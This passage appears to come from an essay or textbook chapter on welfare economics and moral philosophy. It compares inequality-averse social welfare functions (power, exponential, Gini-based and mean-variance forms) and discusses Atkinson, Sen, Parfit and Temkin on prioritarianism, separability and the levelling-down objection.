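| towards infinity | lowest utility | 1 | 80% |

The table shows which values of α would justify a given choice. Preferring (4, 4) to (1, 9) requires an α above 0.5. Preferring even (2, 2) to (1, 9) requires an α above about 1.74, and means accepting a 60 per cent loss of total utility for equality.

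Many non-additive functions also have equivalents. Blackorby and colleagues, who call the equivalent "representative utility", prove that it exists whenever the ranking is continuous and a gain for everyone is an improvement. For (1, 9), suppose both people have the same utility, which rises gradually from 1 to 9. At 1 the equal profile is no better than (1, 9), and at 9 it is no worse. Because the ranking has no jumps, the two must be equally good at some level from 1 to 9. There is only one such level because a higher equal level is always better. Ranking profiles by their equivalents gives the same order as ranking them by W.

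For the exponential family, the equivalent is −(1/κ) times the logarithm of the average of e^(−κu). With κ = 0.13, it is 4 for the profile (1, 9), the same as the power family gives at α = 0.5. Planners also use this formula for other quantities. *A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* (2024) applies it to the distances that residents travel to a facility. Because a longer journey is worse, the sign of κ changes, and the equivalent is the average distance plus a penalty for inequality.

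### Atkinson's index

Atkinson used the equally distributed equivalent to measure inequality of income. His index is one minus the ratio of the equivalent income to the mean income:

A = 1 − (equivalent income)/(mean income).

Atkinson used the power family, with incomes in place of utilities. I write ε for inequality aversion over incomes to distinguish it from α. Atkinson's inequality index is 0 when everyone has the same income. An index of 0.2 means that an equal distribution would be as good as the actual one even if total income were 20 per cent smaller.

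ε = 0 means no aversion, and larger values mean more.

For the incomes (1, 81) and ε = 0.5, the equivalent income is 25 and the mean is 41, so the index is 0.39. This is the 39 per cent of income that the utilitarian in the earlier example would give up to make Ana's and Ben's incomes equal.

Dalton argued in 1920 that a measure of inequality should rest on a view about welfare. He compared average utility with the utility that everyone would have at the mean income. For the incomes (1, 81) and square-root utility, these are 5 and 6.4, a shortfall of 22 per cent. But adding 10 to everyone's utility reduces the shortfall to 9 per cent, even though it doesn't change how a utilitarian would rank distributions. Atkinson avoided this problem by comparing the mean income, 41, with the equal income that would give the same average utility, 25. Rescaling the utilities changes neither income.

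Kolm reached similar ideas independently. In *The Rational Foundations of Income Inequality Measurement* (1999), he traces his paper on the subject to a 1966 conference in Biarritz, whose proceedings came out in French in 1968 and in English in 1969. According to Aaberge and colleagues, Atkinson learned of Kolm's paper only after a journal had accepted his own article.

Dalton had defined social welfare as the sum of people's utilities. Atkinson defined it directly as a function of incomes, and he later made clear that this was not inherently utilitarian. The curve may describe how much good money does people, how a judge weighs one person's income against another's, or both. Suppose utility is the square root of income and a judge has α = 0.5 over utilities. The two square roots combine into a fourth root, which gives ε = 0.75 over incomes. The judge then considers incomes of 1 and 81 as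 good as 16 each, and would give up to 61 per cent of total income for equality. With this utility function, ε = (1 + α)/2, so even a utilitarian, who has α = 0, has an ε of 0.5.

Multiplying mean income by 1 − A gives the equivalent income, so the index splits welfare into mean income and equality, measured by 1 − A. *Tax Salience* (2026) proves that no other equality measure does this. The proof compares an unequal distribution with one in which everyone gets the unequal distribution's equivalent income. The two are equally good, so mean times equality must be the same in both. In the equal distribution, equality is 1 and the mean is the equivalent income. Equality in the unequal distribution must therefore be the equivalent income divided by the mean, which is 1 − A.

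Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, tries to make the index easier to interpret. If it rises from 0.25 to 0.30, mean income has to rise by about 7 per cent to keep social welfare the same. Creedy also considers two people sharing a fixed income. At ε = 0.5, the richer person has 93 per cent of the income when the index is 0.25 and 96 per cent when it is 0.30. At ε = 0.9, the shares are 84 and 87 per cent, because a judge who is more averse to inequality assigns the same index to a less unequal division. An index value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing ε.

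### The leaky bucket

The American economist Arthur Okun proposed a thought experiment in 1975 that gives these coefficients a practical meaning. Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan (2017) describe it with his original figures in *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency*. One family earns $45,000 and four families earn $5,000 each. The government taxes the rich family $4,000 and carries the money to the poor families in a leaky bucket. The leak represents administrative costs and income lost because taxes and transfers weaken the incentive to work. Okun asked how large a leak the reader would accept. His own answer was 60 per cent, which means each poor family receives $400 instead of $1,000. Gaspar and colleagues calculate that this answer implies an ε of about 0.43.

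The calculation is simple for small transfers. Taking one unit from the richer person lowers W by that person's weight, and each unit that arrives raises W by the poorer person's weight. With the power family, the transfer is worthwhile if the fraction that arrives is larger than

(poorer person's level / richer person's level)^(inequality aversion).

In the profile (1, 9) at α = 0.5, a small transfer of utility from Ben to Ana is an improvement if more than (1/9)^0.5, or one third, of it arrives. This threshold falls to 1/9 at α = 1 and to 1/81 at α = 2. A utilitarian, with α = 0, would reject the transfer if any of it were lost.

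These fractions apply only to the first small transfer. As the gap between Ana and Ben narrows, their weights become more similar, so a larger share of each further transfer has to reach Ana to keep W from falling. At α = 0.5, moving from (1, 9) to (4, 4) takes 5 from Ben and gives Ana 3. This 60 per cent is just enough to leave W unchanged.

The difference can affect which coefficient people find reasonable. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, consider a coefficient of 2 and a donor with twice the recipient's income. On the usual description, a small transfer is worthwhile even if 75 per cent of it leaks away, a loss many people would call extravagant. But the same coefficient supports taking a given percentage of the donor's income to raise the recipient's by the same percentage, as long as this does not reverse who is richer. Only half of the money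 then leaks away. People who think in percentages may accept the second description but hesitate over the first, although both describe the same function.

### How much one person may lose for another's gain

Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose a different test. They start from equality and let one person's income rise without limit, then work out how much the other person can lose before the change makes things worse overall. They use incomes, but the calculation is the same for utilities.

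Suppose Ana and Ben both start with a utility of 4. At α = 0.5, the profile (0, 16) is as good as (4, 4), because the square roots add up to 4 in both. Ben's rise to 16 therefore makes up for Ana losing everything. At α = 1, no gain to Ben can make up for Ana falling to zero, but a large enough gain can make up for her falling to any level above zero. For example, (0.01, 1,600) is as good as (4, 4). At α = 2, the function adds up −1/u for each person, which gives −0.5 for (4, 4). Ben's term stays below zero however well off he becomes, so no gain to him can make up for Ana falling to 2 or below.

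For any α above 1, Ana keeps at least the fraction 2^(1/(1−α)) of her starting level, which is half at α = 2 and 71 per cent at α = 3. Fleurbaey and Zambrano conclude that values of α of 1 or less, which are common in applied work, are hard to defend because they allow one person to lose everything to benefit a billionaire. With the exponential family, a person can lose at most a fixed amount, ln 2/κ. At κ = 0.13 that amount is 5.3, so someone who starts at 10 keeps at least 4.7, while someone who starts at 4 may lose everything.

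The protection at α above 1 weakens as more people gain. If two people gain, Ana may fall to 3^(1/(1−α)) of her starting level, which is a third at α = 2. If 99 people gain, she may fall to a hundredth at the same α. At any finite α, large gains to enough people can outweigh nearly any loss to her. A concave g therefore only partly answers critics of utilitarianism who object to sacrificing one person for many.

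### Aversion that changes with the level of welfare

The power family is scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number never changes a ranking. At α = 0.5, (1, 9) is as good as (4, 4), and (10, 90) is as good as (40, 40). Aaberge and colleagues report that Atkinson required his index to stay the same when all incomes change in proportion, which led him to the power function. The exponential family instead keeps its rankings when everyone gains the same amount of utility.

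| Profile | Average | Equivalent, power family (α = 0.5) | Equivalent, exponential family (κ = 0.13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 5 | 4 | 4.0 |
| (2, 18), both doubled | 10 | 8 | 6.4 |
| (11, 19), both plus 10 | 15 | 14.7 | 14.0 |

Kolm gave a political example of the difference. The Grenelle agreements, which ended the French general strike of May 1968, raised all pay by 13 per cent. Labourers who earned 80 pounds a month received about 10 more, and executives who earned 800 received about 100 more. The ratio between their pay stayed at ten to one, but radicals felt cheated because the gap had grown.

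*Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) also drops scale invariance, but does so to reflect how medical priorities change in emergencies. Hospitals normally give priority to the sickest patients, but official guidelines for pandemics and disasters often switch to saving the most lives. New York State's 2015 ventilator guidelines, for example, give priority to the patients a ventilator would most likely save. The paper formalizes this switch with an axiom called increasing inequality aversion, which requires that if an unequal profile is better than an equal one, it remains better when everyone's utility in both profiles shrinks by the same proportion. Inequality can therefore be acceptable when everyone is badly off but not when everyone is better off.

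A simple switch between average utility and maximin does not work, because each rule can produce a level of welfare at which the other should have applied. Suppose society uses average utility in a crisis, when welfare is below 0.4, and maximin when welfare is above 0.4. One patient has a 10 per cent chance of survival, another has 50 per cent, and a single ventilator would double either chance. Under average utility, the stronger patient gets the ventilator. The chances become (0.1, 1.0), and welfare is 0.55, which is above 0.4, so maximin should have applied. Under maximin, the weaker patient gets it. The chances become (0.2, 0.5), and welfare is 0.2, which is below 0.4, so average utility should have applied.

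Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring the level of welfare that determines the rule to be the level that the rule produces. Their functions use sets of weights on people, each adding up to 1. For a given set, welfare is the lowest weighted average of utilities that any of its weights produces. If the set contains only equal weights, this is average utility. If it contains all possible weights, it is the utility of the worst-off person. The set grows as welfare v rises, and v has to satisfy its own equation. In the paper's simplest example, with utilities between 0 and 1,

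v = (1 − v) × average + v × minimum,

which gives v = average/(1 + average − minimum). For (0.1, 0.9) this is 0.36, which is below the 0.4 of the equal profile (0.4, 0.4). Halving all the utilities reverses the ranking: (0.05, 0.45) scores 0.21 and (0.2, 0.2) scores 0.2.

The paper proves that a ranking has this general form, with a set of weights that grows continuously, exactly when it satisfies increasing inequality aversion and four other axioms. Two familiar ones require that a gain for everyone is an improvement and that the ranking has no jumps. Convexity requires that if two profiles are both better than some equal profile, a mixture of them is too. Mixing invariance requires that if (1, 9) is as good as (4, 4), the profile halfway between them, (2.5, 6.5), is exactly as good. The square-root rule violates mixing invariance because it rates (1, 9) as good as (4, 4) but (2.5, 6.5)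 as good as (4.27, 4.27). Echenique and colleagues adopt this axiom partly because it keeps the functions simple, and it seems the least compelling of the five.

In their ventilator model, patients have the same 10 and 50 per cent chances, and a ventilator again doubles them. If there are ventilators for half the patients, the weaker patients come first as long as they are less than about 19 per cent of all patients. If there are ventilators for only a fifth, the threshold falls to 15 per cent.

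An additive function cannot reproduce this switch because it counts each patient's gain separately. A fixed α below 1 always puts the stronger patients first, and a fixed α above 1 the weaker ones, however many ventilators there are. The same holds for the exponential family with a fixed κ, even though that family satisfies increasing inequality aversion. A fixed mixture of the average and the minimum, however, also produces a switch. When there are too few ventilators for all the weaker patients, some of them remain at 10 per cent whatever the hospital does, so only the average can improve. Much of the change in priorities therefore comes from giving weight to the minimum, and the rising aversion mainly makes the threshold depend on supply.

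Inequality aversion might instead fall as welfare rises. Echenique and colleagues characterise a second class of functions with this property and illustrate it with incomes. We may prefer two people earning $50,000 each to one earning $95,000 and the other $25,000, because $25,000 is close to poverty. If all the amounts are doubled, we may prefer $190,000 and $50,000 to $100,000 each. No power function with a fixed ε allows both preferences. At ε = 1, the first unequal pair is as good as about $48,700 each, so equality is better in both cases, and at ε = 0.5 it is as good as about $54,400 each, so equality is worse in both.

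## Should a person's weight depend on how others are doing?

With a fixed concave g, the weight on a small gain for Ana depends only on her own utility. If g is the logarithm, her weight at a utility of 1 is 1, whether Ben's utility is 2, 9 or a million. But many people who object to inequality dislike the gap between Ana and Ben, which depends on both of their utilities. Rank-based functions account for this comparison by weighting each person according to their position in the order from worst off to best off.

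### The Gini-based function

If two people are drawn at random from a society, and the same person can be drawn twice, the Gini-based function is the average of the lower of their two utilities over all possible draws. In the profile (1, 9), the four equally likely draws are Ana and Ana, Ana and Ben, Ben and Ana, and Ben and Ben. The lower utility is 1 in the first three and 9 in the last, so the function gives (1 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3.

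Ana's utility therefore counts three times as much as Ben's. Among n people, the kth worst-off has a weight of 2(n − k) + 1, which makes the weights 5, 3 and 1 in a society of three. Dividing the weighted sum by n² gives the equally distributed equivalent directly, so (1, 9) is as good as 3 each. The same 3 results from taking the average utility, 5, and subtracting half the average gap between the two people drawn. That gap is 0 in two of the draws and 8 in the other two, so half its average is 2. (It is also the average times one minus the Gini coefficient, 5 × 0.6.)

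The weights in Sen's 1974 paper are slightly different: n for the worst-off person, n − 1 for the next, and so on down to 1. They produce the same ranking as the Gini coefficient when the total is fixed, the only case Sen needed, but may not when totals differ. For example, with weights of 2 and 1, (1, 9) is as good as 3.67 each, so it ranks above (3.5, 3.5). The Gini-based function ranks it below.

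Rank weights stay the same however wide the gap is, as long as nobody changes places. A transfer of utility from Ben to Ana is therefore an improvement if more than a third of it arrives, until the two are level. With the power family at α = 0.5, the required share also starts at a third in (1, 9), but it rises towards the whole amount as they converge. Rank weights also keep rankings unchanged when everyone's utility is multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same amount, whereas the power family guarantees this only for multiplication and the exponential family only for addition. Doubling everyone's utility takes (1, 9) to (2, 18) and the equivalent from 3 to 6, and adding 10 to the original utilities takes them to (11, 19) and the equivalent to 13.

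This simplicity has a drawback in larger groups. Among a hundred people, the worst-off has a weight of 199 and the fiftieth has 101. A gain for the worst-off person therefore counts about twice as much as the same gain for someone in the middle, whether she is destitute or only a little behind. Araar and Duclos (2001), in *An Atkinson-Gini Family of Social Evaluation Functions*, combine the two approaches for incomes by applying a curve to each person's income and then weighting the results by rank. Doing the same for utilities, with square roots and the Gini weights, gives (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3)² = 2.25 for the profile (1, 9), lower than the 4 from square roots alone.

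### From the sum to the worst-off person

The weights need not be 5, 3 and 1. Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, extended the idea to a family of rules. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) define this family as the rules that give the worst-off person a positive weight and give nobody a larger weight than someone worse off. The family includes the utilitarian sum at one extreme and maximin at the other.

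| Function | Weights on the worst-off, middle and best-off person | Equivalent of (1, 4, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 1, 1, 1 | 5 |
| Gini-based | 5, 3, 1 | 3 |
| A steeper member of the family | 10, 3, 1 | 2.3 |
| Maximin | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

Leximin is missing from the table because no set of weights reproduces it. It ranks (4, 9) above (4, 4), since the worst-off person has 4 in both and the other person is better off in (4, 9). But it ranks (4, 9) below any equal profile with more than 4 each, such as (4.001, 4.001). No equal profile is exactly as good as (4, 9), so (4, 9) has no equally distributed equivalent. Weights that fall by a factor of a thousand from each rank to the next come close to leximin, but a large enough gain higher up can still outweigh a small loss at the bottom.

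Maximin ranks (4, 9) and (4, 4) as equally good, which breaks the Pareto principle. It is hard to tell whether Rawls meant maximin or leximin. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, finds three answers within one section of Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls writes that an equal distribution is preferable unless another makes both people better off, which would favour (4, 4). He also draws a diagram in which the two outcomes are equally good, as under maximin. Finally, he writes that his principle is compatible with efficiency, which favours (4, 9), as leximin does. Parfit thinks this last answer is Rawls's real view, because people choosing principles without knowing who they will be would have no reason to refuse a benefit that leaves no one worse off.

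### Separability

A social welfare function is separable if its ranking of two outcomes does not depend on the well-being level of anyone who is equally well off in both. Every additive function is separable, because an unaffected person adds the same amount to W in both outcomes. The Gini-based function is not separable, which an example with three people can show.

Suppose Ana and Ben could have either (2, 8) or (4, 4), and that Cara's utility is the same either way.

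| Cara's utility | Ana and Ben at (2, 8) | Ana and Ben at (4, 4) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (5×2 + 3×8 + 1×10)/9 = 4.9 | (5×4 + 3×4 + 1×10)/9 = 4.7 | (2, 8) |
| 0 | (5×0 + 3×2 + 1×8)/9 = 1.6 | (5×0 + 3×4 + 1×4)/9 = 1.8 | (4, 4) |

Moving from (4, 4) to (2, 8) takes 2 from Ana and gives Ben 4, so it is an improvement only if Ana's weight is less than twice Ben's. If Cara has more than both, their weights are 5 and 3, and the move is an improvement. If Cara has less than both, their weights are 3 and 1, and it is not. Adding square roots ranks (2, 8) higher in both cases, because Ana's and Ben's square roots sum to 4.24 rather than 4. Maximin also violates separability, because it ranks (4, 4) higher when Cara has 10 but ranks the two equally when she has 0. Leximin ranks (4, 4) higher whatever Cara has, so a rule can depend on people's order and still be separable.

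The practical case for separability is strong. Blackorby and colleagues point out that an additive function ranks a change affecting only one group without reference to anybody else, so each group or generation has its own smaller version of the principle, and these versions are consistent with one another. A health ministry comparing two treatments then needs to know only how the patients would fare. With rank weights, it must also know where those patients stand among everybody who counts. If that means everybody who has ever lived, the answer could depend on the welfare of Inca peasants.

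But leaving Cara out also means ignoring information. Fleurbaey classifies separability as a limit on what a ranking may take into account, along with requirements such as the exclusion of everything except utilities. Someone who cares about relative position will want to know Cara's utility, because it determines whether Ana is at the bottom or in the middle.

Sen criticised the axiom of additive separability in *On Economic Inequality* (1973) and returned to the subject in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976), where he observes that reducing inequality between two people is a much clearer improvement if they are the whole community than if others are present. Suppose Ana has 1, while Ben and eight other people have 9 each. If Ana and Ben moved to 5 each, inequality would disappear in a society of just the two of them. In the whole group it would fall only a little, because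 Ben would now be behind the eight others. The gaps between all pairs of people would add up to 64, compared with 72 before.

Sen also shows how separability can turn a modest principle into an extreme one. Suppose that when two people's interests conflict, and one of them is worse off than the other whichever option we choose, the worse-off person's interest should prevail. That may seem reasonable for two people, particularly if we can't measure the size of gains and losses. Now suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are at (1, 6, 12).

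1. Moving to (1.1, 6, 8) helps Ana and hurts Cara. Ben is unaffected, so separability lets us judge the move as if Ana and Cara were alone, and it is an improvement.
2. Moving from there to (1.2, 4, 8) helps Ana and hurts Ben. Cara is unaffected, so this is an improvement for the same reason.

Two acceptable steps have given Ana 0.2 and taken 6 from the others. In a larger community, a longer chain of such steps lets one person's tiny gain override everyone else's losses. Sen asks whether this makes sense in a community of a billion, and regards it as the least acceptable feature of leximin. He calls separability "quite overpowering" here, but the chain also needs the principle that the size of a loss never matters. Adding square roots is separable and rejects both steps, since in the first step Ana's gain of 0.1 is worth 0.05 and Cara's loss is worth 0.64. The example is a good reason to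 avoid combining separability with absolute priority, but a weaker reason to give up separability itself.

### Gaps between people and absolute levels

Philosophers draw nearly the same distinction without formulas. Parfit starts from an example by Thomas Nagel, who imagines having one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. Moving to a city would get the handicapped child special treatment, while moving to a suburb would let the healthy child flourish, which would be a much larger benefit. Nagel finds it more urgent to help the handicapped child. In Parfit's illustrative numbers, the healthy child has 20 and the other 10 in the city, against 25 and 9 in the suburb. He stipulates that each unit is an equal benefit to whoever receives it, since otherwise the example would show only that some people get more out of the same resources.

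With those numbers, favouring the city requires a fairly strong aversion to inequality. The Gini-based function favours the suburb, by 13 to 12.5, because the city's benefit is a fifth of the suburb's and gets only three times the weight. The power family favours the city only if α is about 1.9 or more.

Parfit thinks Nagel conflates two reasons for choosing the city. One is that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Parfit calls people who hold this telic egalitarians, and most of them also think that benefits are good, so they weigh equality against the sum of benefits. The other is the prioritarian reason, which he calls the Priority View, and it does not depend on gaps between people. Parfit compares it to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody else existed. On the Priority View, a benefit to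 Ana matters because of how badly off she is, and would matter as much if Ben had never been born.

This is the idea behind summing g(u) across people. Parfit compares utility to income, saying that just as resources have diminishing marginal utility, "utility has diminishing marginal moral importance". The altitude analogy is also an informal argument for separability, because it makes the urgency of Ana's claim independent of how well off others are. Telic egalitarians have no reason to accept that independence, and a rank-based function is one way to express their view.

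The philosopher Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that prioritarianism is plausible but is not a concern for equality. Like utilitarianism, it often recommends transfers to worse-off people, and it values the resulting equality only as a by-product. It cannot explain why some well-off people feel ashamed of being so much better off than others, rather than just sorry that others fare badly. Temkin also considers two people at 10 and 20 who rise to 1,000 and 2,000. Many people would call this better overall, but he finds it hard to deny that the inequality is worse, because the gap has grown from 10 to 1,000. That judgement depends on measuring inequality by absolute gaps, since the Gini coefficient is the same in both cases.

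### The Divided World

In Parfit's best-known example, two halves of humanity are unaware of each other, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. Either half the people have a well-being of 100 and half have 200, or everyone has 140. The average is higher in the unequal world, but many people think the equal world is better. Their reason cannot be the usual bad effects of inequality, such as envy or domination, because the two halves have no contact.

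Parfit also distinguishes deontic egalitarians, who object to inequality only when it involves something like unjust treatment. They can't say that the unequal world is worse, because nobody caused or maintained the inequality. Telic egalitarians and prioritarians can. In Parfit's account, prioritarians prefer the equal world because the gain of 40 for the worse-off half counts for more than the loss of 60 for the better-off half.

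Whether it does count for more depends on the curve.

| Function | Equivalent of half at 100, half at 200 | Better than 140 for everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 150 | yes |
| Logarithm (α = 1) | 141.4 | yes, narrowly |
| Power family, α = 2 | 133.3 | no |
| Gini-based | 125 | no |
| Maximin | 100 | no |

A prioritarian who adds up logarithms ranks the unequal world slightly higher. The ranking reverses only when α is above about 1.17. The Gini-based function ranks the equal world much higher. Someone who prefers the equal world could therefore hold either view.

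The example is more useful for showing that anyone who uses rank weights has to decide which people to rank together. An additive function gives the same result whether we treat the two halves as one society or two, because each person's contribution is fixed. But if we apply the Gini-based function to each half separately, neither contains any inequality, so they score 100 and 200. The average is 150, which now makes the unequal world better than the equal one.

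Parfit thinks telic egalitarians, who hold that inequality is bad in itself, would most naturally apply this view to everyone who ever lives, since it should not matter where or when people live. Some readers will find it hard to believe that inequality between strangers who never meet is bad at all. They could hold that inequality is bad in itself only between people who are in contact, but Parfit finds it suspicious that these are exactly the cases where inequality has bad effects. He suggests that an objection to inequality only within one community is probably an objection to injustice.

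### Levelling down

If inequality is bad in itself, as telic egalitarians believe, removing it must be an improvement in one respect, however it comes about. Suppose a disaster makes everyone who is better off as badly off as the rest. Nobody gains, but the inequality is gone. Telic egalitarians seem committed to welcoming the disaster in one respect, which many people find absurd. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection.

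Parfit's starkest version of the objection concerns sight. Blinding sighted people would make everyone equal in this respect without helping anyone who is already blind. He distinguishes this from redistribution by imagining that all children are born as twins, one of whom is always blind. He is inclined to think that a policy of transplanting one eye from the sighted twin to the other at birth would be justified. The objection applies only when nobody benefits. Prioritarians avoid it because they see nothing good in a loss to a better-off person that helps no one.

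Temkin accepts that a world in which only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world in which everyone is, because it is unfair. He does not conclude that we should blind anybody, since equality is only one of several values and the harm would matter far more. He argues that the objection gets its force from an assumption he calls the Slogan: one situation can't be worse (or better) than another in any respect if it isn't worse (or better) for anyone. Many economists and philosophers rely on this assumption, but Temkin thinks it is false.

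One of his counterexamples comes from Parfit's own work on future generations. People can have children now and use up natural resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. The children born under the wasteful policy will be badly off, but they can't complain that it made them worse off, because different children would have been born under the other policy. Their parents are better off, so the wasteful policy is worse for nobody, yet most people still think it is worse. Temkin also imagines an afterlife in which the wickedest sinners fare better than the saints. He says most people would see something bad about this even if it is worse for no one than an afterlife in which people fare as they deserve.

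These examples count heavily against the Slogan as a general principle, but it is less clear that they weaken the Levelling Down Objection. Parfit, who calls the same assumption the Person-affecting Claim, thinks the objection is more convincing than the claim and gains nothing from it. He considers the view that it would have been better if Hitler had secretly suffered as retribution for his crimes. He rejects this view because he doubts that people have the kind of free will that deserved suffering requires, and he thinks "it would not have been better for him" would be an inadequate answer. So he agrees with Temkin that an outcome might be bad without being bad for anyone. He still finds it hard to believe that blinding people is in any way an improvement, and thinks the objection has "great force" but is not decisive. Someone can reject the Slogan and still share Parfit's reaction to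 the blinding case, and Temkin's argument gives that person no reason to abandon that reaction.

Another reply is that someone can care about gaps and still hold that levelling down is never an improvement overall. Parfit calls people who take this position Moderates. He shows that they don't have to believe that any gain in utility, however small, could outweigh any loss of equality. When nobody loses, inequality can grow only if the better-off people gain, and it can grow a lot only if they gain a lot.

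The Gini-based function calculates the equally distributed equivalent by subtracting half the average gap between people from average utility. If everyone starts at 100 and half the people rise to 200, the average rises by 50 and half the average gap rises by 25, so the equivalent rises to 125. However much the better-off half gains, the increase in inequality offsets only half of the improvement in the average. More generally, the function satisfies the Pareto principle. The equivalent is also the average of the lower utility across all draws of two people, where the same person can be drawn twice. When one person gains and nobody loses, the lower utility in each draw stays the same or rises, and it rises in the draw that picks the gainer twice. Levelling (1, 9) down to (1, 1) therefore lowers the equivalent from 3 to 1.

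Moderates can still reject large gains that come at someone's expense. Parfit's example is a change from 100 for everyone to 70 for half and 200 for the other half. This change raises welfare from 100 to 102.5 under the Gini-based function, but lowers it from 100 to 96 under a steeper function in the same family, which gives the worse-off half four times the weight of the better-off half. The steeper function still ranks 100 for half and 200 for the other half above 100 for everyone.

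Moderates say that levelling down makes things worse all things considered, and some of them hold that a moral theory should be assessed only by such overall verdicts. Parfit (2012) did not think this answered the levelling-down objection, because we should also reject theories that make implausible claims about which facts can make an outcome better. On the Moderates' view, if a disaster removes inequality, that still makes the outcome better in one way, even though the harms outweigh it.

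That reply is fair against someone who believes that inequality is bad in itself, but it does not apply to everyone who uses the function. The Gini-based function can be written as the average minus half the average gap, and the gap term improves when Ben falls from 9 to 1. It can also be written as the average utility of the worse-off person in a random pair, which gives the same number for every profile. Nothing in this second formula improves when Ben falls, because no draw has a higher result than before. Additive functions can be split up too. The square-root function's equivalent is the average utility reduced by an Atkinson index, and levelling (1, 9) down to (1, 1) lowers that index from 0.2 to 0. A prioritarian would say that the index only summarises the ranking and gives no reason for it. Someone who thinks that each comparison between two people should be judged from the position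 of the worse-off one can say the same about the Gini coefficient, and can then agree with the Moderate about every outcome without finding anything good in the disaster.

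## How can average welfare be traded against its spread without penalising gains?

The Gini-based function subtracts a penalty for gaps between people from average utility, but it never ranks an outcome lower because someone gained. Many other functions that combine an average with a measure of spread sometimes rank an outcome lower for that reason. Such functions appeal to people who want separate numbers for the amount of welfare and how unevenly it is divided, and Harsanyi accused Sen of holding a theory of this kind. Whether such a function respects the Pareto principle depends on the measure of spread.

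### Subtracting the variance

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A simple function of this type is

W = mean − λ × variance,

where λ is a positive number that sets how much inequality counts. Take λ = 0.5, let Ana have a utility of 1, and let Ben's utility rise from 1 to 9.

| Profile | Average | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
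| (1, 5) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| (1, 9) | 5 | 16 | −3 |

Ben's first gains raise the score, but once he is 2 ahead of Ana, every further gain lowers it. At (1, 9) the score is 4 points lower than if he had gained nothing. Ana has 1 throughout, so the function penalises gains that harm no one, which violates the Pareto principle.

Some gains lower the score at any positive λ. If two people start equal and one gains d, the mean rises by d/2 and the variance becomes d²/4. The score changes by d/2 − λd²/4, which is negative whenever d is more than 2/λ. In a group of any size, a small gain lowers the score if it goes to someone more than 1/(2λ) above the average. A smaller λ raises this threshold but does not remove it. At λ = 0.01, the threshold is 50 units above the average.

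The ranking also depends on the unit of measurement. In the table, (1, 3) ranks above (1, 1). If we multiply all the utilities by ten, (10, 30) scores −30 and (10, 10) scores 10, so the order reverses. Sen noticed the same defect for incomes in his 1973 article *Poverty, Inequality and Unemployment*. One distribution can be relatively more equal than another and still have the higher variance, just because its mean is higher.

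He also asked which additive function would make social welfare depend only on the mean and the variance. It has to be quadratic, for example g(u) = u − ku² with k positive. The average of g is then the mean, minus k times the sum of the squared mean and the variance. But this function peaks at u = 1/(2k) and then falls, so a gain to anyone past the peak would lower social welfare. Sen called the quadratic assumption quite restrictive.

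A variance penalty lowers the score whether or not the gap between Ana and Ben harms her. If the numbers are incomes, a function that falls when Ben gets richer might still reflect a real loss, since his extra income can make Ana worse off through envy or loss of status without changing her income. If the numbers are utilities, this harm can't justify the penalty, because Ana's utility would already be lower.

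### Subtracting the standard deviation

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it has the same unit as the utilities. For two people, it is half the gap between their utilities. If the two start equal and Ben gains d, the score W = mean − λ × standard deviation changes by (1 − λ)d/2, which is positive for any λ below 1. At λ = 0.5, the profile (1, 9) scores 5 − 2 = 3, the same as under the Gini-based function.

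In larger groups the two functions part. Suppose n people are equal and one of them gains d. The mean rises by d/n, and the standard deviation rises from 0 to d√(n − 1)/n. The score therefore rises only if

λ < 1/√(n − 1).

This is the hardest case, so a λ below the limit won't penalise gains in any other profile either. The limit is 1 for two people, 0.1 for 101 people and 0.001 for a million and one. With λ = 0.5, the gain leaves the score unchanged in a group of five and lowers it in a group of six. Using the standard deviation for a whole country therefore means either breaking the Pareto principle or giving inequality almost no weight.

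The Gini-based function subtracts a penalty of half the average gap between people from the mean. When one of n equal people gains d, the penalty rises by (n − 1)d/n², always slightly less than the d/n by which the mean rises, so welfare still increases.

### The mean times one minus the Gini coefficient

Applied to incomes, the Gini-based function takes its best-known form:

W = mean income × (1 − Gini coefficient).

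Many economists call this the Sen index. Sen (1976) used it in *Real National Income* to compare national incomes adjusted for distribution, although the same product had appeared in a 1972 article by Eytan Sheshinski.

Sen's 1973 article set out axioms that lead to the Gini coefficient when total income is fixed. He treated welfare as a weighted sum of incomes and required a larger weight for anyone whose position everybody regards as worse. The weights depend only on the order of the positions, so the difference in weight between neighbouring positions is always the same. The highest and lowest weights must also be the same for every division of the total. Sen wrote that he did not intend to "lay down [his] life fighting for the acceptance of these axioms", and he thought the restriction to order was the most controversial.

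The product of mean income and equality, measured by one minus the Gini coefficient, passes the Pareto test for incomes as it does for utilities. When someone's income rises, equality may fall, but too slowly to cancel the growth of the mean. If Ana has 1 and Ben's income rises from 9 to 99, the mean goes from 5 to 50, while equality falls only from 0.6 to 0.51.

Amiel and Cowell (1997), in *Inequality, Welfare and Monotonicity*, derived a general condition for a function of mean income and an inequality index to respect gains, meaning that it never falls when someone gains and nobody loses. They asked how much inequality can rise in such cases. For a given rise in the mean, inequality rises most when the whole gain goes to the richest person. In a large population, if such a gain raises the mean by 1 per cent, everyone else's share of total income falls by about 1 per cent, and so does equality,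 measured as one minus the Gini coefficient. A function of the mean and the Gini coefficient therefore respects gains if it does not fall when the mean rises by 1 per cent and equality falls by 1 per cent.

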